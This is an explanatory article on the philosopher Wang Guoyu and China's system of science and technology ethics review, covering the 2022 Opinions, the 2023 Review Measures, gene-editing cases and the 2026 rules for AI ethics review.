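# Wang Guoyu on China's system for the ethical governance of science and technology

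## Wang Guoyu and the Chinese rules on science and technology ethics

Wang Guoyu (also written Guoyu Wang) is a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai. She works on the ethics of medicine, genetics and artificial intelligence, and she argues that ethics review makes innovation more responsible. She means review by ethics committees, which are usually inside a university, hospital, research institute or company and which approve, amend or refuse projects on ethical grounds.

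Chinese policy uses the term science and technology ethics (科技伦理) for the values and rules of conduct that researchers and developers of technology are supposed to follow. Two documents set out the general structure of the system. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "Opinions on Strengthening Ethical Governance of Science and Technology" (the 2022 Opinions) in March 2022. In 2023, ten national bodies issued the trial "Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review" (the 2023 Review Measures), which set out a procedure for applying the policy.

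### Wang's work and her official posts

Wang studied philosophy at Fudan and then philosophy and German in Berlin. She received her doctorate in 2007 from Dalian University of Technology, in a joint programme with the University of Stuttgart. Her Fudan University profile, *Guoyu Wang* (2026), lists a 2018 book on German technology ethics. She has been a professor at Fudan since 2016, and her projects there have mostly been about particular technologies, including brain–computer interfaces and precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and other data.

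Since November 2022 she has also directed an institute for technology ethics, which Fudan runs jointly with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies. In Fudan University's *CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future*, the institute describes its founding as a response to the 2022 Opinions, which had called for more research on technology ethics eight months earlier. It has eight full-time researchers and five postdoctoral fellows. Advising government is one of its four stated priorities, and the science ministry has accepted its ethical guidelines for AI in medical research and clinical practice.

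Wang holds many posts on official and professional bodies. Fudan's profile lists her as a member of the national ethics committee's medical ethics subcommittee and of Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance. Another Fudan page, *Dean*, lists her as co-chair of the China Computer Federation's ethics committee and director of the ethics committee of an international human phenome programme in Shanghai. A speaker's biography in *Notice for First Anniversary Celebration Series of AI-HSS* (2025), from UESTC, a technical university in Chengdu, describes her as a member of the national committee itself. It also lists her as executive president of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which the 2022 Opinions had called for and which is still in preparation.

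So Wang helps to run the system she analyses. She knows committee work from the inside, as few philosophers do. She also has a stake in the system's reputation, which is a reason to look for other evidence when she reports that it works. None of these biographies lists drafting the 2022 Opinions or the 2023 Review Measures among her work. Her closest link to either document is through CAST, which co-founded her institute and is one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Review Measures.

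### The gene-editing case and the state of the rules before 2022

A scandal involving a forged ethics approval pushed China towards tighter rules. News emerged in 2018 that He Jiankui, an associate professor at a university in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and started pregnancies with them. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports the court's findings. He Jiankui and two colleagues recruited couples affected by HIV and edited a gene called CCR5, claiming that this would make the children immune to the virus. They had not verified that the method was safe or effective, and He Jiankui forged the ethics review documents. Two women became pregnant, and three gene-edited babies were born.

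In December 2019 the court convicted He and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague received two years and the other a suspended sentence. The forged review was part of the conduct behind the charge.

According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, an article on Chinese embryo research law, the forged forms convinced the government that its review system could not cope with ethically risky research. China set up a national ethics committee in 2019, with subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI, according to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue in *“Ethics first” reform for medical research in China* that the case showed regulators had to anticipate problems instead of reacting after the fact, though they add that some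 of the resulting policies remain vague.

*Research ethics*, a published discussion among Chinese scholars, suggests why the rules had lagged before the scandal. Qiu, a participant, recalled that policymakers planning a state high-technology programme thought it was time to advance science, not to discuss ethics. Another participant, Duan, said that some scientists and officials still saw looser requirements as a competitive advantage for China. But Duan also said that officials face pressure in the other direction, because they do not want research scandals to become scandals about their own management.

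### What the 2022 Opinions ask for

China Justice Observer's *China regulates norms of science and technology* calls the 2022 Opinions the country's first national-level guiding document on science and technology ethics. The two general offices begin the document by acknowledging that existing arrangements suffered from "imperfect institutional mechanisms, incomplete systems, and uneven development in different fields", as translated in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xiangli Bin, then a vice-minister of science and technology, said in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022) that governance could not keep up with the growth of Chinese science.

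Five requirements for governance follow. The first and best known is "ethics first" (伦理先行), which applies ethical demands from the start of research and throughout it. Its stated purpose is responsible innovation, the idea that a technology's likely effects on people and society should shape its development while it can still be changed. The second requirement is to keep ethics work within the law and to develop that law faster. The third is "agile governance", which means that officials track emerging risks and adjust norms as the science advances. The fourth is that the system suit China's stage of development and its culture, and the fifth is that it stay open to international cooperation.

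An international project has to pass ethics review in every participant's country. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China Daily that foreign scientists could no longer bring studies to China that their home countries considered too risky.

The principles for judging research are also five in number, and most would look familiar to an ethics board anywhere:

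- Research should advance human wellbeing.
- It should respect the right to life, which here takes in dignity, privacy, informed choice and the treatment of laboratory animals.
- It should be fair to different social groups.
- Researchers should control risk and prevent misuse.
- They should be open about what they are doing, especially where the ethical issues are sensitive.

The surrounding language in the 2022 Opinions is less familiar. They place ethics work under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" and count technological self-reliance among its goals, so a committee that applies them is meant both to protect people and to help Chinese science advance. The two aims are often compatible, but the Opinions contain no rule for cases where they conflict.

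The national ethics commission guides and coordinates the system, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles the commission's daily business. Other ministries and local governments supervise their own sectors and regions. The institutions that do the research bear the main responsibility. They must find and deal with ethical risks in their own work and give their ethics committees the means to act independently. For life sciences, medicine and AI, the 2022 Opinions call for specific norms and for research between 2021 and 2025 on legislation. They also require institutions working on sensitive topics in these fields to set up ethics committees.

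### What legal force the 2022 Opinions have

An opinion from the Party and the State Council works as an instruction from the top of the political system to the officials below, and is not a statute. The two offices sent this one out with a notice ordering all regions and departments to implement it, and ministries then wrote more detailed rules. The sanctions it names are recovery of funding, loss of honours and a temporary ban on government-funded research, which ministries, funders and employers are to impose "in accordance with law". Party members also face Party discipline.

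Two details support this reading. The 2022 Opinions urge officials to turn important ethics norms into laws and regulations, which would be unnecessary if the norms already had that status. CSET's translators note that the 2021 draft was titled "Guiding Opinions", and they regard the shorter final title as a step down in authority.

The system's statutory basis is the Science and Technology Progress Law, whose Article 98 commits the state to improving the governance of scientific ethics (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress*, 2021). *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* reports that the amended law also provides for a database of serious breaches of research integrity, in which the ministry records people and organisations that violate science and technology ethics. The 2023 Review Measures cite both the law and the 2022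 Opinions as their basis.

### A project under the 2023 Review Measures

The ten issuing bodies include the ministries for science, education and industry, the health commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a committee of the Central Military Commission. They wanted to fix unclear responsibilities and nonstandard procedures, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. The rules took effect on 1 December 2023. The article numbers and figures below come from CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) and from the official Chinese text in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023).

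Suppose a university hospital wants to implant electrodes in the brains of patients with severe depression and connect the electrodes to a computer. The researchers must first assess the ethical risks, as Article 9 requires for any science and technology activity. If the assessment puts the project in one of the categories in Article 2, they must apply for review. This trial qualifies because it involves human participants, a category that includes work with their biological samples and personal data. The other categories are work on laboratory animals, projects that involve neither people nor animals but may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and anything else for which other rules require review.

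The hospital needs a committee under Article 4, which requires one at any institution that works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and whose research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The drafters did not define "sensitive", so an institution has some room to decide that the duty does not apply to it. Institutions without a suitable committee must commission another committee in writing, and so must people who do research without an employer. In a commentary on the measures, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) single out the rule for unaffiliated researchers as new.

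A committee has at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years and may serve again. They must include scientific peers and experts in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside the institution. The institution must both fund the committee and safeguard its independence. These duties can conflict, and the rules address this mainly by requiring outside members and recusal for conflicts of interest.

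The application includes the research plan, the risks and the measures against them, the sources of funding, the consent forms and a signed commitment to research ethics. Once the committee accepts the application for review, it generally has 30 days to decide. At least five members must attend the meeting, and the different kinds of member must be represented. They consider whether the trial has scientific and social value, whether its risks are reasonable for the expected benefit, and whether patients will understand what they are agreeing to. They can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it. Any decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Researchers who object can appeal only to the same committee.

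Two members can approve a project without a full meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. They can also clear small changes to an approved plan. If either member gives a negative opinion, has doubts or disagrees with the other, the case goes to a full meeting.

The implant trial, by contrast, must go to expert re-review (专家复核), in which outside experts examine a listed high-risk project after the institution's own committee has passed it. The list has seven entries: clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness, basic research that alters the genes of human germ cells or early embryos, the creation of new species, the growth of animals from embryos that carry human stem cells, human–machine systems, certain kinds of algorithm, and certain kinds of automated decision-making.

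The provincial authority or the responsible ministry convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. The panel generally has 30 days and can only agree or disagree, with either decision requiring two-thirds of all its members. It mainly checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, in light of "the requirements of technology development" among other things. The hospital's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's view. This process is lighter than the several rounds of review by local regulators that a ministry official, Dai Guoqing, described in 2022. The authorities can skip re-review where a state licence already makes ethical compliance a condition. Where a ministry has special rules for its own field that fit the spirit of the measures, those rules prevail. Health research on humans has had its own rules since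 2023, as the South China Morning Post's *China’s new bioethics guideline ‘most comprehensive’ since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal* reported.

The hospital registers the project on a national platform within 30 days of approval. It must already have registered the committee there, and it reports there every year by 31 March. The committee normally checks on a listed project at least every six months, compared with at least every twelve months for other projects, and can suspend or stop the project. In an emergency such as an epidemic, the whole review, including any re-review, should generally take no more than 72 hours.

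These rules might not have stopped He Jiankui. A researcher who forges an approval for a listed project now also has to get it past an outside panel and a national register. But the process starts with the researcher's own assessment and application, so someone who tells nobody avoids these checks until a colleague or patient complains.

Article 47 of the 2023 Review Measures lists forging an approval as the first violation, followed by starting a listed project without re-review, working without approval and exceeding what the committee approved. Committee members who falsify documents or neglect their duties are also liable. The Measures set no fines or bans of their own and refer the authorities to existing laws and regulations. The institution investigates first, but if it or its head is the suspect, the case goes to the department above it. The revised version of the Ministry of Science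 and Technology's 2020 rule on research violations, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定*, took effect on 20 March 2026. It also leaves the punishment of ethics breaches to existing law, but investigators may use its procedure, which allows 15 working days to decide whether to take up a complaint and six months to finish the inquiry, with one extension of up to six months.

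## What Wang means by ethical governance and why she defends ethics committees

For Wang, ethical governance includes more than punishing people who forge approvals. She explains it more fully in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* (2023), which she submitted to the Chinese journal *Studies in Science of Science* in December 2022, nine months after the 2022 Opinions appeared. Ethical governance was official policy by then, but she notes that people disagreed about its meaning, scope and limits.

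### The three levels

The Chinese phrase 科技伦理治理 puts the terms "science and technology", "ethics" and "governance" side by side, with no grammar to show how they relate. Wang relates them in three ways, which she calls levels.

On the first level, the authorities govern breaches of ethics by responding when a researcher at the frontier of science does something wrong. On the second, they govern science and technology as a whole, using ethics as their tool because it supplies norms that bind researchers. On the third, the governance itself must be good, which means that its process and purpose must be responsible, serve human well-being and be morally justifiable.

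Wang's word for level, *jingjie* (境界), usually means a degree of attainment, so good governance is presumably the highest of the three. But she counts all three as parts of ethical governance, and a country that governs well still has to deal with breaches.

The brain-implant trial described earlier can illustrate the differences, though the example is not Wang's. Suppose a doctor enrols a patient who is too ill to understand the consent form. Dealing with this breach belongs to the first level. Investigators establish what happened, the hospital looks after the patient, and the authorities punish whoever is responsible, all without having to decide whether the trial was a good idea.

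The second level covers choices that may break no specific rule. For example, the researchers might have no plan for patients whose implants still work when the funding runs out. A committee that treats ethics as a norm for research would raise this before any operation, and could withhold approval until the hospital agreed to maintain or remove the devices. It would also ask who may see the recordings from patients' brains.

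Wang's third level concerns faults in how people govern research. These can occur even when the design is sound and the researchers have followed every rule. A committee might rush its approval because the hospital wants to be first in the country. Or its members might refuse every implant trial because refusal is safest for them, and patients with no other treatment would lose their chance of one.

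This gives critics of the system a useful standard. Under the 2023 Review Measures, for example, researchers can appeal a rejection only to the committee that issued it. A researcher could accept every norm the committee applies and still argue that this is bad governance. The argument would count against the ministries that wrote the rule as well as the committee that follows it.

The third level is also the hardest to apply. In her summary of it, Wang names responsibility, human well-being and moral justification, but does not rank them or say who should judge. Under the 2022 Opinions, ethics work is meant both to protect people and to help make China technologically self-reliant, and an official could present either aim as serving human well-being.

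### Two other readings of ethical governance

Ji Haiqing, a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, read the 2022 Opinions mainly as a change in the timing and scope of governance. In *On the Innovation of the Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology* (2022), he describes a move from passive governance, which deals only with harmful results, to active governance, which covers a technology from its origin to its use. He also sees a widening from research ethics, meaning the professional conduct of scientists and engineers, to the ethics of new products in use, because ethical problems now arise most often there. He wants officials to concentrate on human enhancement and on "ethics dumping", the practice of moving research to a country with weaker rules.

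Ji's passive governance is close to Wang's first level, and his active governance to her second. Xu and colleagues drew much the same contrast between reacting and anticipating. Neither contrast has a counterpart to Wang's third level, though governance can start early, cover everything and still be unjust or badly run. But Ji's point about products in use is a problem for anyone who relies on ethics committees, because a committee judges a research project, and many of the harms that concern Ji appear only after a product has left the laboratory.

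Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen, legal scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, were more interested in who should decide what ethics requires. In *The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization* (2022), they argue that the focus of governance has shifted from technology's physical effects to its effects on values, so the law should stop treating technology as a neutral tool. They want the law to intervene only moderately, by setting up an orderly procedure for ethical deliberation that would produce guidelines with some binding force. They call for self-regulation by society under regulation by the state.

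An institutional ethics committee fits this description well, because the state requires the committee and fixes its procedure, while its members make the ethical judgement. Wang's second level needs norms that a committee can apply, and Zhao and Xie fill a gap in her account by explaining how people who disagree might arrive at such norms. Their procedure cannot guarantee a good purpose, however. A committee could deliberate exactly as the law requires and still serve mainly the prestige of its hospital, and Wang's third level gives grounds for objecting to that.

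The vocabulary has not become clearer since. In *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* (2026), Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University argues that "science and technology ethics" has outgrown both research ethics and the ethics of technology, and now points towards the ethics of a whole society in a technological age. Wang Shuo also finds that traditional normative research gives little effective guidance to people who govern, and recommends surveys, case studies and experiments. That criticism applies to the three levels too, because they describe good governance but do not give officials a way to check whether a particular committee has achieved it.

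### Wang's case for ethics committees

Wang defended ethics committees directly in *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China*, a two-page article published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2024. Writing as someone who leads and serves on such committees, she explains how research ethics developed in China and why ethics review promotes responsible innovation.

Huang Peng, who is also at Fudan's School of Philosophy, writes in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (2024) that ethics committees began in the life sciences and medicine and gradually spread to other fields. China has since made ethics review mandatory for science and technology more broadly.

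Scandal accelerated the later stages, but scientists also contributed to them. Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel (2023), in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, argue that China's scientific community became more adept at shaping policy for responsible research over two decades of rapid growth in the life sciences. Wang's career fits this picture. Fudan University lists an emergency project on the governance of research ethics and integrity among her completed work, funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China from 2018 to 2020. Scientists' involvement matters for whether committees work, because researchers who see review as something officials imposed after a scandal have a reason to do the minimum. They may take it more seriously if their own community helped design it.

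Wang's claim about innovation conflicts with the view, which Duan attributed to some Chinese scientists and officials, that looser requirements give the country a competitive advantage. The idea of responsible innovation offers one reason to side with Wang. A committee can catch a problem while the project is still a plan and easy to change. If the researchers discover it after they have built a device and recruited patients, they may have to abandon years of work.

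Another reason is public trust. In *6岁女童死于基因治疗* (2026), a commentary on a child's death after gene therapy, Qi Zhi argues that a fast breakthrough without strict ethics review is not a real lead, because a loss of public trust and a regulatory backlash can then hold the technology back. Liu Junrong, who directs a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, similarly calls ethics a "navigator" for technology rather than a brake. Liu's comments appear in *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics", 2026), a collection of expert views that Zhang Fan compiled for China Science Daily.

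Wei Lin and Xu Duo make a more modest claim in their 2024 interpretation of China's review rules for medical research on humans. They treat review as one of several safeguards of responsible research and innovation, and they also want ethics education for researchers, research managers and students. This claim is easier to defend because even if a committee improves a plan, the researchers have to carry it out.

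All these arguments imply that review has effects that are measurable in principle. A good test would compare similar projects under stronger and weaker review, and count how many harmed participants, how many stopped early and how many led to a treatment or product that people used. Testing the trust argument would require a longer comparison, because a backlash may come years after the project that caused it.

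### Whether a committee can judge a project in advance

The argument from early correction faces the well-known Collingridge dilemma: people can still change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it is hard to change. *An Analysis of the Epistemological Foundation* (2024), a Chinese paper on forward-looking ethical governance, applies the dilemma to such governance and adds that people also lack suitable standards for checking their predictions. So even a careful committee may approve a dangerous project or stop a harmless one.

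In *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology* (2026), Ma Jie of Suzhou University of Science and Technology suggests a way to deal with this uncertainty. Ma starts from the complaint that review is static while technology keeps changing. Ma proposes reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases, their general principles and their background theories until these fit together. A committee that worked this way would be open to revising its norms and earlier decisions when new evidence arrived.

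The 2023 Review Measures partly allow for this, since they require committees to keep checking on projects after approving them. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to a single approval at the start than to continuing review. But continuing review helps only if committees respond in time, and even the six months allowed between checks on a listed high-risk project can be too long.

### A treatment that a committee had approved

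Qi's commentary concerns a case of this kind in Shanghai, which the journal *Science* and the research-integrity site Retraction Watch had investigated. In 2023, doctors diagnosed a girl with Snijders Blok–Campeau syndrome, a rare developmental disorder caused by mutations in the gene CHD3. Her family contacted a research team and informally provided money for research and treatment. The team designed a base editor, a tool that changes single letters of DNA, to correct her mutation. A virus would carry the editor into the fluid around her brain and spinal cord.

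The hospital's ethics committee approved the study on 2 January 2025. The report on the treatment's toxicity in macaques came on 17 February. All four animals that had received the same type of delivery had moderate to severe liver damage, and one on a high dose also had kidney damage. The family completed the consent procedures shortly afterwards. The six-year-old girl received the treatment on 24 March and died of severe complications a week later. The team published its animal research in early 2026 without mentioning her treatment or its failure.

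The Shanghai case is harder for Wang's position than He Jiankui's. He Jiankui forged his ethics approval, so his conduct is a reason to give genuine committees more power. In Shanghai, a genuine committee approved the study before the toxicity report was finished. Qi asks whether the committee had any way to track the risk after that, and whether the researchers requested another review once the macaque results arrived.

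Those questions matter because the possible failures need different remedies. If the committee never heard about the macaques, researchers need a stricter duty to report. If it heard and did nothing, the problem is the committee's competence or its willingness to stop a study. Qi points out that a regulation on new biomedical technologies, in force since 1 May 2026, requires a new review when researchers substantially change a study. It also requires them to pause and reassess a study, or end it, when serious risks emerge. These rules would help if the committee wasn't told, but much less if it was told and didn't act.

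### Coverage and capacity

Many Chinese universities have been slow to extend ethics review beyond medicine. Li Dan studied 42 of them and found that 12 (28.6%) explicitly required it for research in other fields. The study drew on university and faculty websites, so it measures published rules. Some of the other 30 may review such research without saying so, and some of the 12 may not follow their own rules. Still, a psychologist or sociologist who finds no stated requirement has little reason to apply for review. In CSET's translation, the 2023 Review Measures require review of surveys and observational studies of people, so a university that reviews only its medical research does not comply.

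Liu says that Chinese ethics committees vary in their capacity to judge the cases before them, and that members need professional knowledge as well as ethical awareness. Few people understand every new field that a large hospital may enter, such as brain–computer interfaces and stem cells. At a minimum, Liu says, a committee should hire an independent consultant when none of its members has the right expertise.

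The same unevenness limits the popular time-saving practice of accepting one hospital's review of a study shared by several hospitals. Liu favours this for low-risk observational studies. For invasive new technologies, Liu wants every participating hospital to do at least a simplified review, in which two committee members might examine the plan and the consent form online or by post. Even hospitals in the top official grade differ in their ability to control risks, so a plan that is safe in one may be unsafe in another.

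The 2023 Review Measures provide for commissioned committees and expert re-review, which help somewhat with capacity. According to Zhou, Sun and Zhou, the measures also introduced certification for ethics committees. Certification could reveal which committees lack the necessary skills if certifiers examine the quality of past decisions as well as membership lists and paperwork.

Wang's team has offered its own practical answer, an AI system for ethics review called Mirror. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) announced the second version in July 2026.

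Even better-trained committee members would need concrete measures to apply. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in November 2026 that people in China agree on the principles of technology ethics but have not turned them into action or concrete measures, and that technology changes faster than the rules. Jiang was speaking at the first annual meeting of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which Wang had helped to lead while it was being prepared. Scholars formally founded the society at Fudan on 27 and 28 November, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026). Its first president, Mei Hong of Peking University, said that it would work on ethical guidelines, technical standards and training. This work could give committees the measures that Jiang said were missing.

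### Independence from the institution

More training and clearer standards would not remove the pressure on a committee whose institution wants a project to go ahead. The 2023 Review Measures require independent review, but in the Chinese text from the Ministry of Science and Technology, they leave the institution to provide the committee's staff, offices and money. The same institution may gain funding and prestige from the research under review.

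Qi doubts that an institution's committee can easily restrain its star researchers. A member who votes against a prominent colleague may have to work with that colleague for years. Outside members and recusal reduce this pressure, but in a small field the people best able to judge a project are often the applicant's collaborators or competitors, who have a stake in the result.

Expert re-review is the strongest safeguard in the 2023 Review Measures, but it covers only projects on the official list. That list does not include gene editing in the body cells of a living patient, so it gave the Shanghai hospital no reason to seek an outside second opinion.

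Commissioning another institution's committee would remove the pressure that colleagues exert, but a committee that depends on fees would have a reason to please its clients. Wang's three-level account gives her grounds to take these conflicts of interest seriously, since a process that gives in to an institution's ambitions is hard to justify morally. Her case for committees can hold even if some are weak, but only if most are willing to refuse a powerful applicant. The most direct evidence of that willingness would be how often committees reject or substantially change the projects of senior colleagues.

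## How ethics review applies to AI research and deployment

Wang was writing about large AI models before China had a general procedure for ethics review, let alone special rules for AI. In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Teng Yan, Wang Guoyu and Wang Yingchun (2022) published *Ethics and Governance of General Models*. A general model (通用模型) is a large AI model that developers train on huge amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Wang's two co-authors worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which helped fund the paper and was building such models.

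### The 2022 paper on general models

Teng and her co-authors trace most of the risks to two properties, emergence and homogeneity. Emergence means that abilities nobody built in can appear during training, so developers cannot fully predict what a model will do. Homogeneity means that many products share the same design or even the same underlying model, and therefore the same faults.

The risks in the algorithms concern reliability. When OpenAI researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on a green apple, one of the company's vision models classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Such errors matter little in a game but could be dangerous in medical diagnosis or driving.

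Training data create bias and privacy problems. In a test on 10,000 photographs of faces, OpenAI's image model CLIP was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Training data can also contain names, addresses and medical details, and every product built on a model trained on such data carries the privacy risk.

Computing power raises questions of justice as well as energy use. In one comparison of language models, estimated emissions from training ranged from 0.012 to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. People in rich countries get most of the benefit, while poorer countries and future generations bear more of the climate damage.

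Teng and colleagues argue in their paper that models now mediate between people and the world. They draw on the philosopher Don Ihde, who distinguished several ways technology can do this. Glasses, for example, extend the wearer's sight, whereas a dashboard gives readings that the driver has to interpret. Teng and colleagues argue that a general model can do both, and they call the new relation "human–model (data)–world". People who learn about the world through a model see a reflection of its training data, including the prejudices and gaps. If they use the model as an extension of their own thinking, they also need to understand how it reaches its answers, which is hard with deep neural networks. Teng and colleagues conclude that humans must play a larger part in the process.

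The three thought existing safeguards were too piecemeal. Developers were filtering toxic text with a tool that scored a comment by the share of raters who found it toxic. A score of 0.6 meant that six in ten raters found the comment toxic, but it did not measure how toxic the comment was. OpenAI was also reviewing how other companies used GPT-3, and the paper warns that review becomes less effective if model providers monopolise the power to conduct it.

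The paper proposes multidisciplinary ethics committees, transparent rules and third-party review. It also recommends ethics training for researchers and users, better tools for correcting data and models, and design methods that incorporate values from the start.

Later rules include much of this. The trial "Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services" (the 2026 AI Measures) require expertise from several disciplines, allow outside centres to review projects, and provide for continued review after approval. The paper did not necessarily influence these rules, since the Ministry of Science and Technology had announced national norms for ethics throughout the AI life cycle in September 2021, a year before the paper appeared.

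The match is also incomplete. The 2026 AI Measures include no instruction to examine energy use. They make each institution responsible for its own projects, which limits a model provider's power over other companies. However, the provider's own committee still normally reviews the underlying model.

The paper's examples are mostly systems that classify images or complete text. It does not cover people who become attached to a chatbot, or AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so it is only a partial guide to what a committee now has to judge.

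### The institute's guidance on medical AI

Wang's institute has turned these general concerns into practical advice for medicine. According to Fudan University, the institute released a *Handbook of Ethics in AI-Assisted Medical Imaging* at the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. It covers basic concepts, the underlying technology, where doctors use the technology and how they should work with it. Imaging is a good example of mediation because a radiologist whose software has already marked part of a scan may look less carefully at the rest.

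The science ministry has accepted the institute's wider guidelines on medical AI, but this does not make them binding. The institute's recommendations on regulating large language models have also appeared in *Reference for Policy Decision*, an internal policy publication. The institute produced all of these, so they are weaker evidence of Wang's personal views than the articles she signed.

Hospitals have reason to want such guidance. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, says in Zhang Fan's collection that Chinese medical staff know a lot about medical AI and expect a lot from it, but use it little. Their trust in it depends partly on whether anyone has settled who is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong.

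### What the 2026 AI Measures require

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued the 2026 AI Measures on 20 March, with immediate effect. The ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development.

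In the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures, Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Review Measures, so only organisations working in ethically sensitive fields must have an ethics committee. A company without a committee must still get any project within the scope of the rules reviewed. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, describes the duty more broadly, as requiring a committee at every organisation that develops AI.

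Local authorities or ministries may set up an "ethics review and service centre", a new kind of body, within an existing organisation. These centres have full-time staff and offer review, training and advice. Their users include institutions whose committees lack the necessary skills, and developers without an employer.

Reviewers examine six aspects of a project:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
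- **Fairness:** how the developers chose the training data, and how they prevent discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a term that Geopolitechs connects with ride-hailing and food-delivery workers.
- **Control:** whether the system can withstand extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can guide it and intervene.
- **Transparency:** whether the developers disclose its purpose, workings and risks, and try to make its results explainable.
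- **Accountability:** whether logs allow people to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the project protects personal data from collection to use.

Three kinds of project also need expert re-review: human–machine integration systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health. These categories closely match the AI entries on the 2023 list. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a European standards project in China, compares them with the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act. But the Chinese categories only trigger an extra review and are not a formal system for classifying AI.

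The authorities may waive re-review if a project already needs registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. This significant exemption could apply to many systems that influence public opinion, since recommendation algorithms and generative AI are common ways of doing so. The public could lose a safeguard if the regulator handling registration or approval doesn't examine ethics thoroughly.

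### Changes from the August 2025 draft

The earlier version, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), required committees at institutions "with the necessary prerequisites", so a company could have argued that it lacked the resources. In the final version, the duty depends on how sensitive the work is, which is a better test because a small company can build a dangerous system.

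The final version also bars a service centre from both reviewing and re-reviewing the same project. The MIIT draft let centres do both kinds of work without this restriction, so a centre might have checked its own decision. The final version makes privacy a separate subject of review and drops respect for intellectual property from the list of principles.

The final rules are weaker than the draft in one respect. The draft required applicants to assess the risks from a system's "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final version mentions only its expected use. A committee can still raise misuse, but applicants now have a better excuse for leaving it out. This matters most for general models, whose developers cannot foresee everything people will do with them.

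Wang is not known to have commented publicly on the draft or the final measures. CAST, which co-founded her institute, helped to issue both, and she has defended ethics committees in general, but neither fact shows what she thinks of these rules.

### A companion chatbot tested on patients

Suppose a hospital and a software company want to test a companion chatbot on patients with depression. The chatbot talks to them every day, remembers what they have said and encourages them to continue their treatment. The project falls within the 2026 AI Measures because a bad reply could harm a patient's health. The 2023 Review Measures also apply because the patients are research participants. This matters because informed consent is not among the six aspects in the AI Measures.

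The project leader applies to the hospital's committee, or to a service centre if the committee cannot handle the case. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users. It must also include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The plan should explain what happens if a patient mentions suicide at night.

The members at the meeting must include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. They might ask whether the chatbot works equally well for older patients and speakers of regional dialects, whether a nurse can interrupt it, and whether the company can read the conversations. They should also ask whether patients will come to depend on it, which satisfaction ratings may not reveal. A patient who stops seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company may still report being very satisfied.

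If the company built the chatbot on another developer's general model, it may be unable to tell the committee what was in the training data. This is the homogeneity problem from the 2022 paper, and a hospital committee can do little to solve it. The committee could still test how the finished chatbot behaves, or refuse the trial until the company provides better evidence.

The committee has the usual 30 days to decide. Applicants who object have three working days to appeal. If their reasons are good enough, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days.

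It is unclear whether the trial then needs expert re-review. The chatbot is meant to affect patients' emotions, but the 2026 AI Measures do not define a "human–machine integration system". If the term covers only devices such as brain implants, the chatbot falls outside the entry for such systems. It might still fall under the entry for autonomous decisions if it determines when to alert a doctor without human input. A cautious committee would seek re-review, because patients with depression are vulnerable and the harm could be fatal.

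### What happens after deployment and updates

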